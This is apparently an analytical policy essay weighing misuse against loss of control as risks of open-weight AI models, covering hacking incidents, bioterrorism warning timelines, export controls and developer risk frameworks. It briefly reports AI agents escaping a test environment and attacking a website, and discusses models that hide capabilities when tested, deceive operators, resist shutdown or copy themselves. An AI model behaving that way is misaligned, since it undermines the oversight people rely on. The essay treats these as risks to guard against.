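Alexander thinks misuse would go differently, with criminals using open-weight models to hack people, cause billions of dollars of damage and provoke a ban long before the internet becomes unusable. He expects bioterrorism to follow a similar course because most bioterrorists are incompetent. The non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists have a median death toll of zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Someone's anthrax letters might then kill two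 people instead of one, and he expects the government to panic and ban everything at that point.

He therefore advises people who fear superintelligence to say honestly what they predict about open weights and take no action. He thinks the coalition behind open weights is too strong for a preventive campaign to succeed. He also thinks the coalition is partly right, since open weights let people own their AI instead of using it on a few companies' terms.

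This advice is for campaigners with limited influence and applies less well to a government. The White House already encourages open weights and has reportedly exempted American ones from its review of new models. It would face lobbying if it changed course, but it wouldn't have to persuade anyone else to act. It could accept Alexander's reasoning about political effort and still take precautions now.

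### Whether small harms come first

Hacking has so far followed his forecast fairly well. So many serious software flaws came to light in October 2026 that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. The discovery of flaws doesn't show that anyone exploited them, but in December, in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, Cimpanu (2026) reported a large-scale theft whose victims included Harvard University and the Japanese investment firm SoftBank.

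The clearest link to open weights comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

The American response to the year's incidents has been much milder than a ban. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists a voluntary accord, a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several AI companies, and a task force that will consider how existing liability laws apply to them. None of these steps stops a company from publishing weights, and the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation.

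China has gone further. On 16 October two ministries proposed banning or restricting exports of 40 technologies, many of them in AI, and told companies to start registering such exports immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have since reduced the hacking ability of new models, and that Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

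This looks like the reaction Alexander predicted, but safety may not be the main reason for it. Charles Li, an analyst who tracks hacking in the region, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. A government that restricts models because they are valuable may not restrict the most dangerous ones.

Governments also sometimes act before any disaster, contrary to Alexander's view of politics. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the US order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, followed a company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Officials could act by writing to one company, but a letter would have achieved little if Anthropic had already published the weights. Early action is therefore easiest with closed models, which need it least because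 access to them can still be cut off later.

Alexander also counts on hacking to alert governments to the danger from biology. It might not if governments respond only to the harm they have seen. Tencent, for example, cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model, but that does not stop someone from using the model for virology. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects models' biological abilities to reach a harmful level soon.

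### Whether the warning would come in time

Alexander concedes that his argument has a weak point. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is progressing so fast, that there might be no attempted attacks after AI makes bioterrorism twice as effective but before it makes it a thousand times as effective. He thinks this is unlikely because AI should also make attacks more frequent.

A simple model shows how much depends on that reply. Suppose people attempt attacks at random, at an average rate of $a$ a year, and investigators recognise a share $v$ of them as AI-assisted. The chance of no recognised attack in $T$ years is then

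$$e^{-avT}$$

Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or three years if effectiveness doubles every four months. The doubling time and the inputs below are invented.

| Attempts a year ($a$) | Share recognised as AI-assisted ($v$) | Chance of no warning in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | 22% |
| 0.5 | Half | 47% |
| 2 | Half | 5% |

If AI quadruples the number of attempts, the chance of no warning falls from 47 to 5 per cent, so Alexander's reply could be enough. But if progress is also twice as fast, the interval shrinks to 18 months and the chance rises to 22 per cent.

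Open weights probably reduce the share of attacks that investigators recognise as AI-assisted, because developers have no record of what an attacker asks a private copy. Police could catch someone who had mailed anthrax and never learn that they had used a model. Nobody would ban open weights in response to an attack that didn't appear to involve AI.

A recognised warning must also leave enough time to act. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues against waiting for clear evidence of harm, because people may discover that a model was too dangerous only after it has been released and misused. It calls for developers to demonstrate that a model is safe first, and to release only as much of it as the evidence supports.

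A ban can't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The security company ThreatBook had a similar problem on a smaller scale in November, when it withdrew the open-source edition of CyberStrikeAI, an AI-driven network-testing tool that criminals had used in several campaigns. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework* reports that ThreatBook removed the software from GitHub but still had to warn users about copies appearing elsewhere. CyberStrikeAI is a tool for directing models rather than a model, but weights would spread in the same way.

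Still, a ban would stop the release of newer models. Suppose the first recognised attack came when models made attackers twice as effective, and governments took a year to ban new releases. If that multiple doubled every four months, the best published model would by then make attackers 16 times as effective, far short of a thousand. If the first recognised attack came when models made attackers 250 times as effective, the multiple would reach 2,000 after the same delay.

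Alexander's plan can therefore work even though published weights are permanent, provided the warning comes early, every country with capable developers joins the ban, and people don't improve the old models much afterwards. These conditions are plausible for hacking, where attacks happen every day, but much less certain for biology.

### Whether loss of control would come without warning

Incidents involving AI agents have already provided some warning that people could lose control of them. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved closed models, but Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Ding and Anderson. Kimi K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites.

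Many researchers regard such behaviour as a foreshock, in Alexander's sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes models' growing tendency to undermine control as an early warning of loss of control. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to this research agenda, which was published in July. The US government has also reacted, through the September accord, which commits companies to preventing models from gaining unintended access to other systems.

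But these warnings could fade as models improve. The Singapore Consensus also covers models that can detect when they are being tested and may then hide their capabilities. If developers train away the misbehaviour they can see, the model may misbehave only when nobody is watching, and a fall in reported incidents would then look like progress. Misuse is usually harder to overlook. A ransomware gang, for example, can't get paid without telling its victims what it has done.

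Some human attackers also hide, as at Pearl Harbor, Alexander's example of a concealed strike. A state programme or a patient terrorist group could use a private model for years without carrying out a small attack first. Incompetent bioterrorists like those on Wikipedia's list would probably give warning, but they aren't the ones most likely to start a pandemic.

So the two risks differ in degree. Ordinary hackers and clumsy agents will probably cause small harms before large ones, but a patient group with a pathogen or a superintelligence that plans ahead might not. The loss of control that open weights most plausibly add comes from careless operators and self-copying software, and is mostly of the clumsy kind. If superintelligence appears first in a closed laboratory, Alexander's argument supports working on alignment there, but it doesn't justify neglecting the biological risks of open-weight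 models.

### What each ranking asks of a government

If misuse is the larger risk, a government should worry most about what a determined attacker could get out of a model. The fullest plan for this comes from Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers filter hazardous material from training data, test what each model can do after hostile fine-tuning, and repeat the relevant tests whenever the training, the tools or the form of release changes materially.

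They also want stricter limits on dangerous abilities in open models than in closed ones, partly because amateurs can download a version that a more skilled team has already altered.

The developer would use its results to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It would publish a green model, restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and hold back a red one. The limits for each zone depend partly on how well society could cope with the harm. If hospitals patched their computers faster and DNA companies screened every order, a model that would otherwise be yellow might become green. A government that wants more open models can therefore help by paying for public defences.

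Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai first gave the model to selected security partners, then offered it as a service, and published the weights last. The delay gave defenders some time to prepare, but Anthropic's testers still got past the published model's safeguards with simple techniques. Staged release can help society prepare for a model even if it doesn't make the model safer.

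If loss of control is the larger risk, testers would instead look for models that deceive their operators, resist shutdown or copy themselves. A good result would apply only to the version they tested, because an operator's fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. Operators and hosting companies would therefore have to do much of the safety work. A companion report to the Singapore Consensus gives ten principles for running agents, including limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, keeping records that others can check, and making sure people can interrupt the agent.

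A government could require hosting companies to offer such protections by default and require operators of powerful agents to report serious incidents. It could also make cloud companies check who is renting very large amounts of computing power, so they can cut off an agent that nobody is supervising.

| Measure | Use against misuse | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of biological and hacking ability after hostile fine-tuning | High | Some, because they show what damage an agent could do |
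| Filtering of training data | High in biology, low in hacking | Low |
| DNA screening and faster software repairs | High | Some, because they also obstruct agents |
| Tests of alignment and autonomy | Some, because attackers want agents that work alone | High, until someone alters the model |
| Duties on operators and hosts | Some, but attackers can run private copies | High for ordinary businesses |
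| Limits on large-scale computing | Low in biology, some in hacking | Some, but small models need little computing power |

Most of the measures help somewhat with both risks, so a government unsure which is larger could start with tests before release and faster software repairs. The ranking matters more for deciding how to promote open models. If misuse is the larger risk, the US government can encourage small firms to use existing models fairly freely, and should reserve its caution for new models that are clearly more dangerous than existing ones. If loss of control is the larger risk, it should also attach conditions to its campaign for adoption, and could use the campaign to distribute safe settings and advice.

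Policy can also combine promotion with testing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The think tank admits that few models would be both good enough to beat the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The schedule might also pressure evaluators to pass a model that was nearly safe enough.

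### How recent proposals rank the two risks

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they find "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. This is a fair summary of the incidents so far, but evidence would be hard to collect even if the effect were real because, as they point out, developers of open-weight models can't see how people use them.

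They also don't omit loss of control entirely. They include accidents in which fine-tuning for a harmless purpose weakens a model's safeguards, or a flaw in one popular model causes many applications to fail together. Either could be the start of a loss of control. They also take their limits for release from an earlier framework that covers loss of control, so a developer following them would not release a model that crossed the framework's red line for that risk.

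In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues make a similar division. They discuss open-weight models as a misuse problem, and recommend worst-case testing, data filtering and tools for tracing harmful models. They cover loss of control under a separate heading, along with laboratories' use of AI to develop and oversee other AI. This fits the view that loss of control will happen first in a laboratory. But the document is a research agenda, so its headings may reflect which specialists should work together more than which risk is larger.

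The two documents also aren't independent, because Brian Tse sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and Oskar Galeev was one of its lead writers. Z.ai has a commercial reason to prefer rules that allow most open releases, although its framework would sometimes require it to hold back a model.

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei's first concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to this, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His second concern covers both misuse and alignment problems, and he doesn't rank one above the other.

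He thinks the United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The first two measures mainly address his first concern, though he expects the chip controls to help indirectly with his second concern by slowing the training of models that American law can't reach. Both measures would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors.

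The third measure is the most useful for open-weight models because Amodei wants the tests to cover hacking, biology and alignment. A government could adopt it without first deciding whether misuse or loss of control is the larger risk. He says the tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten it too. But he doesn't specify what a developer should do with an open-weight model that fails, and that decision would cause most of the conflict.

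### Where export controls can help

Export controls limit what companies may send abroad. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can still reduce the danger, but only if governments apply them at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

American rules have not restricted the publication of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced models. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the controls excluded any model whose developer had published its weights. A company could therefore avoid the controls by publishing. The Trump administration withdrew the rule later that year.

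The June 2026 order to Anthropic applied to a closed product. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company in any country could download it, according to an article in Lawfare. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, so foreign users did lose something, but the order also gave them a reason to switch to open models.

Computing power is an easier target. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department posted a rule against this. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) summarises the rule as making chip sellers know their customers' customers. The department aims to slow China down, but similar checks could also help cloud companies notice an AI agent renting machines for itself.

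Critics doubt that such controls achieve much. An article in Just Security argues that they may gain time but are unlikely to determine who leads in AI, since innovation now spreads through open weights and developers in many countries. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. But a delay of a few months may still help with the risks of open weights, because it would give defenders time to repair more software and laboratories time to learn more about how their agents behave.

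A more basic limitation of chip controls is that they slow only the Chinese models that the US government discourages, not the American ones it promotes. The controls can even conflict with promotion, because when an American company publishes weights, Chinese developers get a model trained on chips they aren't allowed to buy.

China's draft export controls could change the comparison more. They would cover core technologies of models that meet certain thresholds. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, these include training with 10^26 computing operations, two trillion or more weights, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. China's commerce ministry says most AI technologies could still leave the country, and access to AI services online would remain outside the rules. ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear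 what counts as exporting a model, so the effect on published weights is uncertain.

If China's best developers stop publishing weights, American promotion of open weights will matter more for both risks. An American company can now argue that criminals and careless firms would use Qwen or Kimi if it withheld its own weights. Without new Chinese releases, an American model could be the most capable one anyone can download, and much of its added risk would then come from the decision to publish it.

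### The cost of restricting open weights

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disagrees with both rankings and argues that the main risk at present is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. Open models are cheaper and easier to adapt, they give closed companies more competition, and they make it harder for a government to control people's access to information. Alexander shares some of this concern, which is serious because if three companies and their regulators decided what everyone could ask an AI, they could abuse that power.

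But Cato does not weigh these costs against the risk of a pandemic or of an AI agent that nobody can stop. It also wrongly says that Claude attacked Hugging Face, when the agents belonged to OpenAI. The mistake doesn't affect its point that an open-weight model helped Hugging Face investigate the attack.

The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* makes a more practical case against a ban. It cites a survey by the startup investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. It also asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to one that an American startup had improved, or to a version hosted in Europe. It proposes punishing harmful conduct instead of restricting the technology.

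The threat of punishment works reasonably well against criminals who want money and fear prison. It does little to deter a terrorist who is willing to die, and after a pandemic, punishing the culprit would come too late. With loss of control, there may be no culprit who intended harm. Making careless operators pay for the damage would give them a reason to supervise their agents, but a small firm could not pay for a catastrophe.

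These objections are much stronger against a ban than against testing. If a government delays a harmless model by two months, startups lose some time and money, but a dangerous model can't be recalled once it is released. Repeated delays could still do real damage, especially if competitors with closed models helped to write the tests, so the tests would need deadlines and independent evaluators.

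An article in Tech Policy Press takes roughly this position. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says they should not be exempt from the duty to reduce risk. Under that approach, the White House would review only the few American open-weight models that come close to the best closed ones.
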